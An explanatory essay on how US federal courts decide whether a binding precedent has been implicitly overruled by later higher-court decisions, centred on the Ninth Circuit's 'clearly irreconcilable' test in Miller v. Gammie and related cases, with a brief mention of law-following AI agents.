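# When Later Higher-Court Decisions Implicitly Overrule a Binding Precedent

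## Binding precedent and how a later decision can undo it

In American federal law, a precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts may or must follow, and it is binding when they must follow it. A binding precedent normally keeps its force until the court that made it, or a higher court, overrules it by name, or until Congress changes the statute it interpreted. Sometimes none of this happens, but a higher court decides a different case on grounds that undercut the old decision's reasoning. Judges must then decide whether the old precedent still binds them, which depends a good deal on which court made it and which court is applying it.

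The question also matters for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own. Under a proposal called law-following AI, developers would design these agents to obey the law and refuse unlawful instructions. Such an agent would need a way to decide when an earlier official interpretation of the law is no longer binding, even though no court has withdrawn it.

### How a case moves up, and whose decisions bind

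Suppose a baseball player in Oregon sues his club under the antitrust laws, the statutes against monopolies and agreements that restrain competition. His case starts in a federal district court, which is a trial court. If he loses, he has a right to appeal to a court of appeals. There are thirteen of these courts, known as circuits. Twelve each cover a region, and the thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears cases on particular subjects such as patents and customs. Oregon is in the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states and two Pacific territories.

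A panel of three judges normally decides the appeal. The losing side can then ask the circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning as a full court, which requires a majority vote of the active judges. In most circuits, all the active judges then sit. The Ninth Circuit has too many for that, so its en banc court consists of the chief judge and ten others. The only further appeal is to the Supreme Court, which chooses nearly all of its cases.

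The Supreme Court chooses to hear very few cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), parties filed 3,856 cases in the Court's 2024 Term, and the Court decided 68 after argument. In fiscal year 2025 the twelve regional circuits published 3,420 precedential opinions. On most questions of federal law, then, a decision by three circuit judges is the highest ruling that people in that circuit will get, often for years.

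On federal law, every court must follow the Supreme Court. A circuit panel's published opinion binds the trial courts and later panels of that circuit, a rule lawyers call the law of the circuit. Judge Heytens of the Fourth Circuit has described such a ruling as binding there unless the Supreme Court or the en banc court abrogates it. The opinion does not bind courts outside the circuit, so a panel in another circuit may read the same statute the opposite way. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 appellate decisions from 2025 in which the court acknowledged such a disagreement among the circuits. A trial judge's ruling does not bind any later judge.

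Vertical stare decisis (the Latin means roughly "to stand by things decided") is the duty of a lower court to follow the courts above it. Horizontal stare decisis is a court's practice of following its own earlier decisions, and the law of the circuit is a strict version of it. The Constitution refers to "one supreme Court" and to "inferior" courts, which gives the vertical duty at least a plausible basis in the text. It has no comparable language for the horizontal duty. An Eighth Circuit panel held in 2000, in *Anastasoff v. United States*, that the judicial power itself obliges an appeals court to follow its past decisions, but the full court vacated that ruling as moot within the year.

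Dickman (2020) argues in *Conflicts of Precedent*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, that *Anastasoff* was wrong. Judges of the founding period treated precedent more loosely than the panel supposed, he writes, and the circuits seem to have begun following their own decisions rigidly only in the mid-1950s, as their caseloads grew. If the Constitution required horizontal stare decisis, trial courts would also have to follow their own past rulings, and they do not. Judges can make exceptions to a practice they created for convenience, and every circuit has made one for panel decisions that an intervening Supreme Court decision (one issued after the precedent in question) contradicts. The circuits disagree about how much contradiction is required.

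### Holdings, reasons and two ways of overruling

Only part of a judicial opinion is binding. The holding is the rule the court needed to decide the case, and the reasoning is its explanation for adopting that rule. Most of the difficulty with implicit overruling arises when a later court rejects an old case's reasoning without addressing its holding.

The Supreme Court's 1953 decision in *Wilko v. Swan* shows the difference. An investor had agreed in advance to take any dispute with his broker to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides in place of a judge. The Court held that such an agreement was void for claims under the Securities Act of 1933, because that Act forbids investors to waive compliance with its provisions. Its two main reasons were that arbitration lacked the certainty of a lawsuit and that the Act was meant to give buyers of securities a wide choice of courts. The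 holding covered only agreements made before a dispute arose, and courts uniformly declined to extend it to agreements made afterwards.

In 1987, in *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon*, the Court considered the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, whose ban on waivers had the same wording. This time it enforced the agreement to arbitrate, and it explained at length why it no longer distrusted arbitrators as it had in *Wilko*. *Wilko*'s holding still stood because *McMahon* concerned a different statute, but the Court had rejected most of the reasoning behind it. An investor who sued under both Acts on the same facts could now have the 1934 Act claim sent to arbitration while the other stayed in court.

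In 1989 the Supreme Court expressly overruled *Wilko* by announcing that it was doing so. In implied overruling, a precedent loses its binding force because a later decision conflicts with it, although no court has said so. A court that meets a relevant precedent can follow it, distinguish it (show that the new case differs in some way that matters) or overrule it, and *Overruled by Implication* treats these as the only options. If a higher court has neither followed an old decision nor left room to distinguish it, it has therefore overruled that decision, whether or not the judges mentioned it.

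People disagree about when a later decision has implicitly overruled a precedent. The official list *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* warns that in many cases readers must deduce the overruling from the principles of related cases, and that any such list will reflect differences of opinion. The unclear cases are undermined precedents, whose reasoning a later decision has weakened but not clearly displaced.

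### Baseball goes back to court

Dickman illustrates the problem with an altered version of legal history. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, did not cover professional baseball. In the 1950s it applied the Act to professional boxing and then to football. By the time the Court reconsidered baseball's exemption in *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the exemption was an outlier, but the Court kept it on grounds of stare decisis.

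Now suppose that an appeals court had created the exemption. At Time 1 a circuit holds that the Sherman Act does not reach baseball. At Time 2 the Supreme Court holds, without mentioning baseball, that the Act reaches boxing and football. At Time 3 someone sues a baseball club in the same circuit, and the case reaches a three-judge panel of the appeals court.

The Time 1 decision is exactly on point, and the law of the circuit requires the panel to follow it. But the panel must also obey the Supreme Court, which issued the Time 2 decisions, and if one commercial sport after another falls under the Act, it is hard to see why baseball should be different. The Supreme Court has not decided a baseball case, however. If the panel keeps the exemption, it applies a rule that the Supreme Court would probably reject, but if it drops the exemption, three judges undo a decision that normally only the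 en banc court or the Supreme Court can undo.

Dickman limits this difficulty to cases that meet three conditions. First, the circuit precedent must govern the new case directly. If the Time 3 suit had concerned hockey, the old baseball decision would have been no closer to it than the boxing decision, and the panel should simply have followed the higher court. Second, the Supreme Court's decisions must be strong enough that the panel would have followed them if the circuit had never ruled on baseball. Weaker decisions would not bear on the question enough to matter. Third, the Supreme Court must not have decided the question itself. A Supreme Court ruling on baseball would already have overruled the circuit's exemption.

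I think the second condition is the useful one for understanding what "undermined" means in practice.

It requires judges to consider what they would decide if the circuit had never ruled. A precedent is undermined if they would not adopt it today because of what the Supreme Court has since held.

### Three positions a court can be in

The baseball panel faces an undermined precedent of its own circuit, the first of three situations that recur in the cases. Its vertical and horizontal duties conflict, and each circuit has its own rule for resolving this. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, from *Miller v. Gammie* (2003), a panel may abandon the old precedent only if it is "clearly irreconcilable" with the intervening decision.

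A trial judge in the same circuit who faces the same baseball precedent has no horizontal duty, because both the circuit's decision and the Supreme Court's come from higher courts. Dickman concludes that the more directly applicable of the two binds the trial judge, so a circuit precedent that later cases have merely undermined remains good law in the trial court. He would give panels wide freedom to discard such precedents, but would let trial judges disregard a circuit decision only if they conclude that the Supreme Court has itself overruled it. The trial judge still has to decide whether the precedent has been only undermined or actually overruled, which is the hard part.

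Finally, any lower court, trial or appellate, may face a Supreme Court precedent that has been undermined. The Supreme Court set its own rule for this situation in the case that overruled *Wilko*.

In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), investors who had put about $400,000 into securities sued their broker after losing money. The trial court sent most of their claims to arbitration but kept those under the 1933 Act, as *Wilko* required. The Fifth Circuit reversed because it found that later decisions had reduced *Wilko* to "obsolescence". The Supreme Court agreed that the 1933 Act claims belonged in arbitration and overruled *Wilko*, but it said the Fifth Circuit should not have taken that step on its own authority. Under the direct-application rule that the Court set out, when a Supreme Court precedent directly applies but seems to rest on reasons that other decisions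 have rejected, "the Court of Appeals should follow the case which directly controls" and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court.

So the Fifth Circuit had predicted the law correctly but was still wrong to act on its prediction. Justice Stevens, who dissented because he would have kept *Wilko*, criticized the Fifth Circuit more harshly, calling its conduct an "indefensible brand of judicial activism". He also listed seven trial-court decisions that had departed from *Wilko* after *McMahon*.

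The Court repeated the rule in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997). Twelve years earlier, in *Aguilar v. Felton*, it had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons under a federal programme, and a trial court had issued a permanent injunction to that effect. The parties under the injunction later asked for relief from it, as the extracts in Education Week's *Court* (1997) recount. The Supreme Court granted it and overruled *Aguilar*, by five votes to four according to the O'Connor Institute's *Agostini v. Felton*, but held that the trial court had been right to refuse relief. In the passage that Election Law Blog reproduces, the Court declined to say that other courts should conclude that a later decision has overruled an earlier one by implication, and it again quoted the rule from *Rodriguez de Quijas*.

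*Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (2026) contrasts a prediction model of vertical precedent, in which lower courts try to decide as the current Supreme Court would, with an authority model, in which they apply the precedents the Court has issued. The Fifth Circuit guessed right about *Wilko*, but predictions can fail, and the justices may change before a case reaches them. Since the Court hears only a tiny share of federal cases, it could not correct the wrong guesses one by one. The article favours the authority model, though it finds the Court unclear about which later developments a lower court may consider when it reads an old precedent.

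The rule still affects how lower courts decide cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How to Follow Supreme Court Precedent* describes a Sixth Circuit case, *Thompson v. Marietta Education Association*, about a law that made government employees accept a union as their exclusive representative. The law seemed to conflict with the principles behind the Supreme Court's decision in *Janus v. AFSCME*, but the panel followed an earlier precedent that had upheld such arrangements. In *How the Prohibition on "Under-Ruling" Distorts the Judicial Function*, Bryant and Breedon object to what they call the "Agostini Rule" because it requires lower courts to disregard the inconsistency that later rulings have created. The rule was perhaps hardest to apply to the Lemon test for church-state cases, which the Supreme Court eventually described as long abandoned although it had never overruled it.

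The rule covers later court decisions but not changes to the statute itself. *Vertical Precedent in the Challenge to Male-Only Draft Registration (and Beyond)* (Dorf on Law, 2020) gives a hypothetical in which the Supreme Court reads "navigable waters" in a statute to include wetlands, and Congress then amends the statute to exclude them. In that case, a trial court can apply the amendment without waiting for the Supreme Court.

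The rule also does not govern circuit precedents. The version quoted in *Agostini* is about "a precedent of this Court" and reserves the Supreme Court's power over its own decisions, although the opinion's preceding sentence about implied overruling, read alone, might seem to cover any earlier precedent. A panel that drops its circuit's baseball exemption does not intrude on that power, and if anything gives the boxing and football decisions their full effect. The law of the circuit constrains the panel, but the circuit's judges made that law and can adjust it. A trial judge who must keep applying the exemption does so out of duty to the circuit, and the circuit's judges can decide how far that duty goes.

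The Supreme Court created baseball's antitrust exemption in 1922, so under the direct-application rule every lower court would have had to honour it after the boxing and football decisions, however odd it looked. If a circuit court had created the exemption instead, a panel of that circuit might have been free to discard it.

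## Miller v. Gammie and the "clearly irreconcilable" test

The Ninth Circuit adopted its rule for undermined precedents in *Miller v. Gammie* (2003), a case about a foster child. In December 1996, Nevada's child welfare agency took a twelve-year-old boy, whom the court called Earl Doe, and his older brother from their home. Both had suffered severe physical and sexual abuse there, and the agency also wanted to keep them from abusing others. Nancy Gammie, a social worker, handled Earl's case, and Fran Zito, a therapist at the agency, treated him. The agency won custody of Earl in the Nevada juvenile court. A year later, Gammie moved him from an emergency shelter to the home of a couple, John and Jane Roe, who had two young children.

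Gammie did not tell the Roes that Earl was abusive. The next day she reported the placement to the juvenile court without mentioning the Roes' children. When Jane Roe asked Zito whether the children were safe with Earl, Zito told her she had nothing to worry about. Two months later the Roes' son told his parents that Earl had molested him, and Earl admitted it after his arrest. These are the complaint's allegations, which the courts had to accept as true at that stage.

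Guardians sued on behalf of both boys. The Roe boy's claims settled, leaving Earl as the plaintiff, who said the officials had violated his own civil rights by placing him there. He sued under section 1983, the 1871 statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. Gammie and Zito claimed absolute immunity, which protects an official from suit however bad the conduct. Without it, they would still have had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established rights.

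The trial judge neither granted nor denied Gammie and Zito's motion to dismiss. He wanted to know exactly what each of them had done, so he gave the parties 120 days to gather evidence on the immunity question alone. Gammie and Zito appealed, and a three-judge panel ruled for them. Judge O'Scannlain wrote that the panel was "profoundly disturbed" by the placement, which he compared to "putting an oil lamp in a dynamite bunker". But the panel could not distinguish the facts from those of an earlier circuit decision, *Babcock v. Tyler*, and a panel may not overrule the circuit's precedents. The circuit then voted to rehear the case en banc.

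### What Babcock had decided

In the Ninth Circuit's *Babcock v. Tyler* (1989), four girls in state care moved from Louisiana to Washington, where caseworkers recommended placing them with their aunt and her husband, Lee Michael. The caseworkers never checked his criminal record, which included charges of rape, attempted rape and sexual assault. Michael abused all four girls and his own daughter, and received a 55-year sentence. One of the girls and the father of two of the others sued two caseworkers under section 1983.

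The plaintiffs conceded that caseworkers might be immune for starting dependency proceedings, in which a court decides whether a child needs state care. They argued that supervising and placing the children afterwards was "purely administrative" work. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that caseworkers "need to exercise independent judgment" until the case closes, and that fear of ruinous lawsuits would impair that judgment and deprive the juvenile court of information it needed. The court saw little sense in protecting caseworkers only until the finding of dependency.

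The *Babcock* court said that the caseworkers' actions "may or may not be prosecutorial in nature" and did not decide which they were. It concluded that the caseworkers were absolutely immune because everything the plaintiffs complained of had happened "in connection with, and incident to, ongoing child dependency proceedings". *Babcock* therefore contains both a policy reason for immunity, the need for independent judgment, and a rule about its scope, under which a connection to the proceedings is enough.

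### Immunity follows the function

The text of Section 1983 contains no immunities. The Supreme Court has read some into it, reasoning that Congress knew in 1871 which officials the common law (the law made by judges) already protected from suit and would have said so if it had wanted to remove that protection. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Court gave prosecutors absolute immunity for starting a prosecution and presenting the state's case. It did not decide whether they had the same immunity when acting as administrators or investigators. In *Meyers v. Contra Costa County* (1987), the Ninth Circuit extended absolute immunity to social workers, treating the decision to start dependency proceedings like a decision to prosecute. *Babcock* extended the immunity to what social workers did after that decision.

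Four years after *Babcock*, the Supreme Court decided *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993). A court reporter had lost many of her notes from a bank robbery trial, and the convicted man, who waited four years for his appeal to be heard, sued her. The Ninth Circuit had held that court reporters were absolutely immune. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

The Court reasoned that an official who claims absolute immunity must justify it, because courts presume that qualified immunity is enough. The official has to point to someone who did a comparable job at common law and was immune for doing it. Official court reporters did not exist for most of that period, so the reporter compared herself to the judges who once took notes at trial. The Court rejected the comparison because those judges chose what to write down, while a statute requires reporters to record everything word for word. Even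 if judges had once made verbatim transcripts, the Court added, she would still have had to show that they were immune for that task. The difficulty of her work and its importance to appeals did not justify absolute immunity either.

The defendant in the Supreme Court case *Kalina v. Fletcher* (1997) was a prosecutor in Washington State. She filed three documents to obtain an arrest warrant and personally swore to the facts in one of them. Two of those facts were wrong. She wrote that the suspect had never had any connection with the school where police found his fingerprints, although he had installed partitions there. She also wrote that a shop employee had identified him from photographs, which was untrue. The suspect spent a day in jail.

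The Court held that she was immune for drafting the documents, judging the evidence sufficient and deciding to file charges, because these were an advocate's work. Swearing to the facts was a witness's work, and the common law had allowed people to sue a witness who obtained an arrest by a malicious and unfounded complaint. Quoting one of its earlier decisions, the Court said that immunity depends on "the nature of the function performed, not the identity of the actor", which means that one person could be immune for one sentence of a document and open to suit for another.

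The en banc Ninth Circuit compared these decisions with *Babcock* and concluded that an official's connection to a judicial proceeding was "no longer a relevant standard". A court must identify what the official did, then ask whether the common law of 1871 gave absolute immunity for that kind of act. *Meyers* met this test because it protected only the decision to start proceedings, but *Babcock* did not, because it protected a whole phase of a social worker's job. On the facts alleged, Zito had only provided diagnosis and treatment, which did not resemble judging or prosecuting. Gammie's role was less clear, though the court doubted that choosing a foster home would qualify for absolute immunity.

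The trial judge had only postponed his ruling on immunity, so there was no decision to appeal. The court instead treated the appeal as a petition for mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court. Whether to grant it depended on whether the trial judge had clearly erred. The court held that he had not, and left Gammie and Zito free to claim immunity again once the evidence was in.

### The wording of the test

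No court had overruled *Babcock* when the trial judge declined to apply it and the panel applied it. Chief Judge Schroeder, writing for the en banc court, used the case to decide whether the trial judge or the panel had understood its duty correctly.

Earlier Ninth Circuit panels had stated the rule more loosely. In 1983 and 1985, panels said that they *may* re-examine a circuit precedent that a Supreme Court decision has "undermined", and the 1985 panel added that the two cases must be "closely on point". A 2002 panel repeated this. In *United States v. Nachtigal* (1993), the Supreme Court had held that the Ninth Circuit erred by not following an intervening Supreme Court decision, even though that decision had not expressly overruled the circuit's precedent.

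Under the new test, a precedent is no longer binding when its "reasoning or theory" is "clearly irreconcilable with the reasoning or theory of intervening higher authority". The court reworded the test later in the opinion, saying that the issues in the two cases "need not be identical". But the higher court must have undermined the older decision's theory or reasoning so badly that "the cases are clearly irreconcilable".

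A judge applying the test compares the reasoning of the two decisions, and the higher court need not have decided the same issue. Neither *Antoine* nor *Kalina* involved a social worker, so if the court had required identical issues, *Babcock* would have remained binding until the Supreme Court took a case about child welfare. The word "clearly" sets how strong the conflict must be. The second phrasing is slightly ambiguous, because "the cases" could mean the reasoning of each or the result of each, and later panels have had to work with that ambiguity.

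The older decisions permitted panels to re-examine a precedent, but under *Miller*, when the conflict is clear, panels and district courts "should consider themselves bound by the intervening higher authority" and should reject the old opinion as "effectively overruled". This fits with the rule that panels may not overrule one another because, in form, the panel only recognises that the Supreme Court has already overruled the precedent.

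Trial judges have the same duty as panels because they too cannot overrule a circuit decision but can recognise that a higher court has done so. Dickman would give panels more freedom than trial judges, but *Miller* applies the same threshold to both.

Trial judges use the test. The legal database vLex counts 1,653 cases that cite the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Miller*, some of them presumably for its law of immunity. In one, from 2016, a federal trial judge in California concluded that two circuit decisions involving Indian tribes no longer bound his court. In another, from 2021, a trial judge in the same state weighed Supreme Court cases against a circuit precedent and found no need to go as far as calling them clearly irreconcilable.

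"Higher authority" covers more than the Supreme Court. *Miller* itself includes a state's highest court on questions of that state's law. An extract from *Ortega-Mendez v. Gonzales* (2006), reproduced by the legal-research site Norton Tooby, adds the Ninth Circuit's own en banc decisions, so an en banc ruling can displace panel precedents that it never mentions.

The en banc court compared reasoning rather than results because it considered a court's reasoning part of its precedent. It quoted a 1989 article in which Justice Scalia wrote that lower courts must follow a higher court's "mode of analysis" as well as its holdings. It also quoted Justice Kennedy's view that stare decisis covers a court's explanations of the governing rules of law. *Ortega-Mendez*, quoting a Ninth Circuit decision issued a few months after *Miller*, stated flatly that the mode of analysis binds panels. Under that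 rule, a panel must follow the method in *Antoine* and *Kalina* when deciding whether social workers are immune.

This is in some tension with the direct-application rule, which keeps a Supreme Court precedent binding after the Court has rejected its reasons. When a higher court rejects the reasons for a circuit precedent, Ninth Circuit panels must stop following it. The court justified this choice by its position as an intermediate court, which it said should keep its own law consistent unless doing so would conflict with the reasoning of the courts above it.

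In the baseball example from the previous section, the outcome depends on the courts' reasons. Suppose the circuit exempted baseball from the Sherman Act because each game takes place in one state and the travel between states is incidental. Suppose the Supreme Court then holds that boxing is interstate commerce because promoters sell tickets and broadcasts across state lines, wherever the fight happens. The two reasons clearly conflict, so a panel should drop the exemption even though the Supreme Court's case was not about baseball. But if the Supreme Court held only that the exemption does not extend to boxing, without explaining what interstate commerce is, the panel would have to keep the exemption. The two results would be odd together, but the reasons would not clearly conflict.

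### The separate opinions

Judge O'Scannlain, who had written the panel opinion, also sat on the en banc court. He agreed that *Babcock* should be overruled and that the trial judge had not erred, but he refused to join the part of the opinion that contains the test. Judge Tallman joined him. O'Scannlain wrote that he was as comfortable with the new result as he had been uncomfortable writing the old one, and that both followed from the principle that the en banc court can overrule a panel decision but a panel normally cannot. It was his "firm conviction" that only en banc review could have produced this outcome.

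He may have meant less than that sentence suggests. He reasoned that *Antoine* and *Kalina* had not "so clearly undermined" *Babcock* as to let a panel discard it, though they showed that its central holding had "at best, an uncertain future". On this reasoning, his objection is more to how the majority applied the test than to panels ever having such a power, since he wrote of what panels "normally" cannot do. In his view, *Babcock* was only an undermined precedent, and the remedy for that was en banc review, which the circuit had just used.

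The court presented *Babcock* as an example of clear irreconcilability, but a unanimous panel had thought the decision still binding, and two of the eleven en banc judges did not think the conflict was clear even after the rehearing. If experienced judges disagree about whether the same three opinions conflict, the conflict is perhaps less clear than the majority's language implies.

Judges Tashima and Kozinski disagreed about whether the test itself was binding. Statements a court did not need for its decision, called dicta, are normally not binding. Once a circuit rehears a case en banc, the panel's opinion no longer counts, so Tashima reasoned that the en banc court needed to decide only whether *Babcock* was still good law, not whether the panel had been right to follow it. He nonetheless considered the test authoritative, because an en banc court supervises the circuit's panels and could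 otherwise never tell them how to treat old precedents.

Kozinski disagreed. He thought a court makes binding law whenever it expressly resolves a legal question the parties present, and he mocked the idea of binding dicta. A more direct answer to Tashima is that the trial judge had not applied *Babcock* either, and the en banc court was reviewing him for clear error, so whether he was free to disregard the precedent was arguably part of the case. Whoever was right, panels have treated the test as law ever since. Tashima had sat on the *Babcock* panel in 1989 as a visiting trial judge, and in *Miller* he joined the opinion that discarded *Babcock*.

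### Did Antoine and Kalina really displace Babcock?

In *Recent Cases*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, Jackson (2003) argued that *Antoine* and *Kalina* had not overruled *Babcock*, and that the mistake of holding otherwise exposed a flaw in the test. He read *Babcock* as resting on social workers' need for independent judgment. *Antoine* denied immunity to a court reporter, who exercises no judgment, and *Kalina* denied it to a prosecutor who was testifying. Neither decision concerned officials who make difficult discretionary choices. If those two cases were enough to overrule *Babcock*, he wrote, then nearly any circuit decision "in even distant tension" with the Supreme Court's would be at risk. He called the test "unbounded" and argued that it would let randomly chosen panels undo the circuit's work largely as they pleased.

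Justice Thomas had observed in 1994 that the Supreme Court had never decided whether social workers get absolute immunity at all, so Jackson found it hard to see how the Court could have settled when they get it. He also found it difficult to explain why the en banc court had used the same two decisions to overrule *Babcock* and leave *Meyers* in place.

The text of *Babcock* does not support the main claim. Jackson granted that if the panel had relied on the "mere relationship" between social workers and the court process, the later cases arguably threatened its holding. The panel did rely on that relationship, at least in part. It declined to say whether the caseworkers' acts were prosecutorial and protected the caseworkers because their acts were connected with the proceedings. *Antoine* ruled out that reasoning. A court reporter's transcript is closely connected with an appeal, but the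 Court still denied the reporter absolute immunity.

*Kalina* also limited the independent-judgment reason. The Supreme Court wrote that the interest in independent judgment applies "only when the official is performing functions that require the exercise of prosecutorial discretion". It also cited *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), where a police officer argued unsuccessfully that applying for a warrant takes as much judgment as a prosecutor's decision to indict. Discretion therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for this kind of immunity. A social worker choosing a foster home exercises judgment, but she would still have to show that the choice resembles a judge's or a prosecutor's work, which *Babcock* had not required.

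His other two points are weaker. The objection that the Supreme Court had not ruled on social workers applies to any test that looks beyond identical issues, so it assumes the answer to the question *Miller* decided. And the court could keep *Meyers* while discarding *Babcock* because deciding to open a case resembles deciding to prosecute, and monitoring a placement does not. The Ninth Circuit (2008) kept to that line in a later suit over allegedly false statements in a petition, giving social workers absolute immunity for the quasi-prosecutorial decision to institute proceedings. According to Courthouse News, the mother accused two California social workers of inventing evidence, and the full court threw out a 2003 decision that had protected social workers who gave juvenile courts false information. The court's division is much the same as the one the Supreme Court drew for the prosecutor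 in *Kalina*.

A better objection, related to Jackson's, is that the functional approach was not new in 1993. *Malley* dates from 1986, and the line about function and identity that the Court quoted in *Kalina* comes from a 1988 decision. In a footnote to *Kalina*, the Court traced the idea back to 1880. The *Babcock* panel itself cited *Malley* and asked whether a "function" was an integral part of the judicial process. One could conclude that *Babcock* was wrong when it was decided, and that *Antoine* and *Kalina* only made the error easier to see. If so, O'Scannlain was right that correcting it was up to the en banc court, because a panel has no power to correct an ordinary error by an earlier panel.

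A little evidence supports this reading. In an unpublished ruling three years after *Antoine*, the Ninth Circuit (1996) affirmed the dismissal of a suit over a death in foster care. The trial court had found two defendants absolutely immune, and the parties were still arguing over how to read *Babcock*. One member of that panel, Judge Rymer, later joined the majority in *Miller*. But *Antoine* did add something, because the *Babcock* panel had asked whether the official's work was integral to the judicial process, and the Supreme Court denied absolute immunity to someone whose work plainly was. The reasoning of the two cases therefore conflicts, and on balance the conflict seems enough to meet the test as the court wrote it, though perhaps not by much.

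So Jackson's complaint about the test is stronger than his example, because *Miller* gives panels no way to separate a clear conflict from a strong one. He wanted a rule that did, and preferred that circuit precedents survive unless the Supreme Court explicitly overrules them. He also spoke well of a standard O'Scannlain had proposed in 2002 for a related problem, under which a panel must leave the precedent alone "where there is room for doubt". Another procedure he favored was the D.C. Circuit's, in which a panel first circulates its opinion to all the judges. The Ninth Circuit then had twenty-seven active judges, and Jackson suggested that the consent of a majority might be enough.

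### How later panels narrowed it

The Ninth Circuit kept the "clearly irreconcilable" test but made it harder to satisfy. *Lair v. Bullock* (2012), which Dickman quotes, combined stricter wording from *United States v. Delgado-Ramos* (2011) and *United States v. Orm Hieng* (2012). "It is not enough for there to be some tension" between the later decision and the precedent, or for the later decision to "cast doubt" on the precedent. A panel must apply the precedent if it can do so "without running afoul of the intervening authority".

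The last sentence changes how a judge approaches the comparison. Under *Miller*'s own wording, she decides whether two lines of reasoning clash. Under *Lair*, she starts from the old precedent and looks for a way to keep applying it, and she may abandon it only if every way would violate the later decision. This is close to what O'Scannlain and Jackson wanted, since any reasonable way of keeping the precedent now counts in its favour.

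The meaning of "running afoul" is less obvious, and *Babcock* shows why it matters. Suppose the 2002 panel had used the *Lair* wording. Granting Gammie immunity would not have contradicted the result in *Antoine* or *Kalina*, which concerned a court reporter and a prosecutor. If a panel runs afoul of a decision only by contradicting what it held, *Babcock* would have survived and O'Scannlain's panel would have been right. But granting immunity without looking for a common-law counterpart would have ignored the method those cases prescribe. If the mode of analysis also binds, as it does under *Ortega-Mendez*, ignoring that method would run afoul of them too, and *Babcock* would have fallen, as it did in 2003.

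Only the second reading leaves *Miller* intact, and three-judge panels have no authority to change an en banc court's rule. The *Lair* sentence should therefore mean that a panel keeps a precedent it can apply while also using the higher court's method. In practice, this gives a panel wide latitude to keep a precedent, because a judge can nearly always find some difference between the two cases and say that the later decision did not reach the issue. In *United States v. Duarte*, a gun-rights case, the circuit divided over how much it matters that the Supreme Court has replaced a precedent's method altogether.

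Jackson expected *Miller* to make circuit precedent unstable. Seventeen years later, Dickman grouped the Ninth Circuit with the courts that take a narrow view of when a Supreme Court decision displaces circuit precedent, including the Eleventh, where conflicting reasoning is not enough to displace it. The Ninth Circuit's approach narrowed because panels added conditions case by case, while the wording of the 2003 en banc test did not change.

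## How other circuits' tests lead to opposite results

In 2005 the Supreme Court changed how federal judges sentence people, and the Ninth and Eighth Circuits each had to decide whether a similar precedent of their own was still binding. The Ninth Circuit kept its precedent, but the Eighth Circuit dropped its own and attributed the disagreement to the different tests the two courts apply to undermined precedents. Few pairs of cases bear so directly on whether the choice of test decides results, but the tests explain less of the difference than the Eighth Circuit suggested.

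### Proof at sentencing after Booker

Federal judges calculate sentences with the Sentencing Guidelines, which date from 1987. Each crime has an offence level, which certain facts raise or lower, and a table gives a range of months based on the final level and the defendant's criminal record. The judge finds most of those facts after the conviction, without a jury. Normally the prosecution must prove them by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not.

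A single fact can greatly raise the sentencing range, and in 1986 the Supreme Court remarked that such a fact might become "a tail which wags the dog" of the crime itself. The Third Circuit drew on this remark in *United States v. Kikumura* (1990) and required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, for any fact with an extreme effect on the sentence. The Ninth Circuit followed and came to treat the higher standard as settled law. The Eighth Circuit recognised the same exception, but Dickman cites a 2008 decision that lists the circuit's cases as recognising the standard without applying it.

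Until 2005 a judge normally had to sentence within the Guidelines range. In *United States v. Booker* the Supreme Court held that this mandatory system violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial, because it let judges impose higher sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the Guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they may sentence outside it.

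In October 2003, Sue Ellen Staten and another woman rented adjoining motel rooms. Staten helped carry a microwave oven into the room where the other woman's boyfriend had set up equipment to make methamphetamine. Police arrested her there, and the motel's guests were evacuated. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Her offence level started at 12, but the Guidelines raised it to 27 if the manufacture had created a substantial risk of harm to human life or the environment. The trial judge in Montana found such a risk, which more than doubled her sentence, to 63 months.

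In *United States v. Staten* (2006), the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because the sentencing judge had relied mostly on dangers that every methamphetamine laboratory poses and had used too low a standard of proof. The second reason depended on whether the circuit's higher standard still applied after *Booker*. Judge Berzon used the "clearly irreconcilable" test from *Miller v. Gammie* and concluded that it did.

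She reasoned that the constitutional ruling in *Booker* concerned the right to a jury, and that the Supreme Court had not discussed standards of proof or the due process right from which the higher standard came. In her view, the remedy, which made the Guidelines advisory, did not remove the need for the higher standard either, because that standard had always depended on whether the disputed fact raised the sentence, not on whether the judge was obliged to raise it. In *Kikumura* itself, the judge had used his discretion to go far above a range that was then mandatory. She added that the circuit still required a preponderance of the evidence after *Booker*, and that if due process no longer mattered at sentencing, prosecutors would not have to meet any standard.

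Three years later, in *United States v. Villareal-Amarillas* (2009), an Eighth Circuit panel abandoned its circuit's version of the exception. According to Dickman, the panel thought the exception was meant to keep one fact from forcing an unfairly long sentence, and after *Booker* a judge who finds a sentence unfair can impose a shorter one. In a footnote, the panel said that its conflict with the Ninth Circuit "may be more apparent than real". A Ninth Circuit panel could re-examine an earlier decision only if a Supreme Court decision was clearly irreconcilable with it, whereas an Eighth Circuit panel could do so if the Supreme Court decision "undermines or casts doubt on" it. Dickman takes the two circuits' decisions as proof that the difference in tests can determine the outcome.

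The tests cannot fully explain the opposite results. Berzon's panel heard no argument against the higher standard because the government had accepted that it applied. The government did not announce that it would argue the opposite in future cases until after the court first published its opinion. The Ninth Circuit's en banc court had also restated the higher standard in 2006, a year after *Booker*, though without mentioning *Booker*. Berzon did not rely on that restatement, but a panel that wanted to drop the rule would have had to explain why the restatement did not bind it. The Eighth Circuit also gave up an exception that it had mostly discussed rather than applied, which is easier than giving up one that trial judges use.

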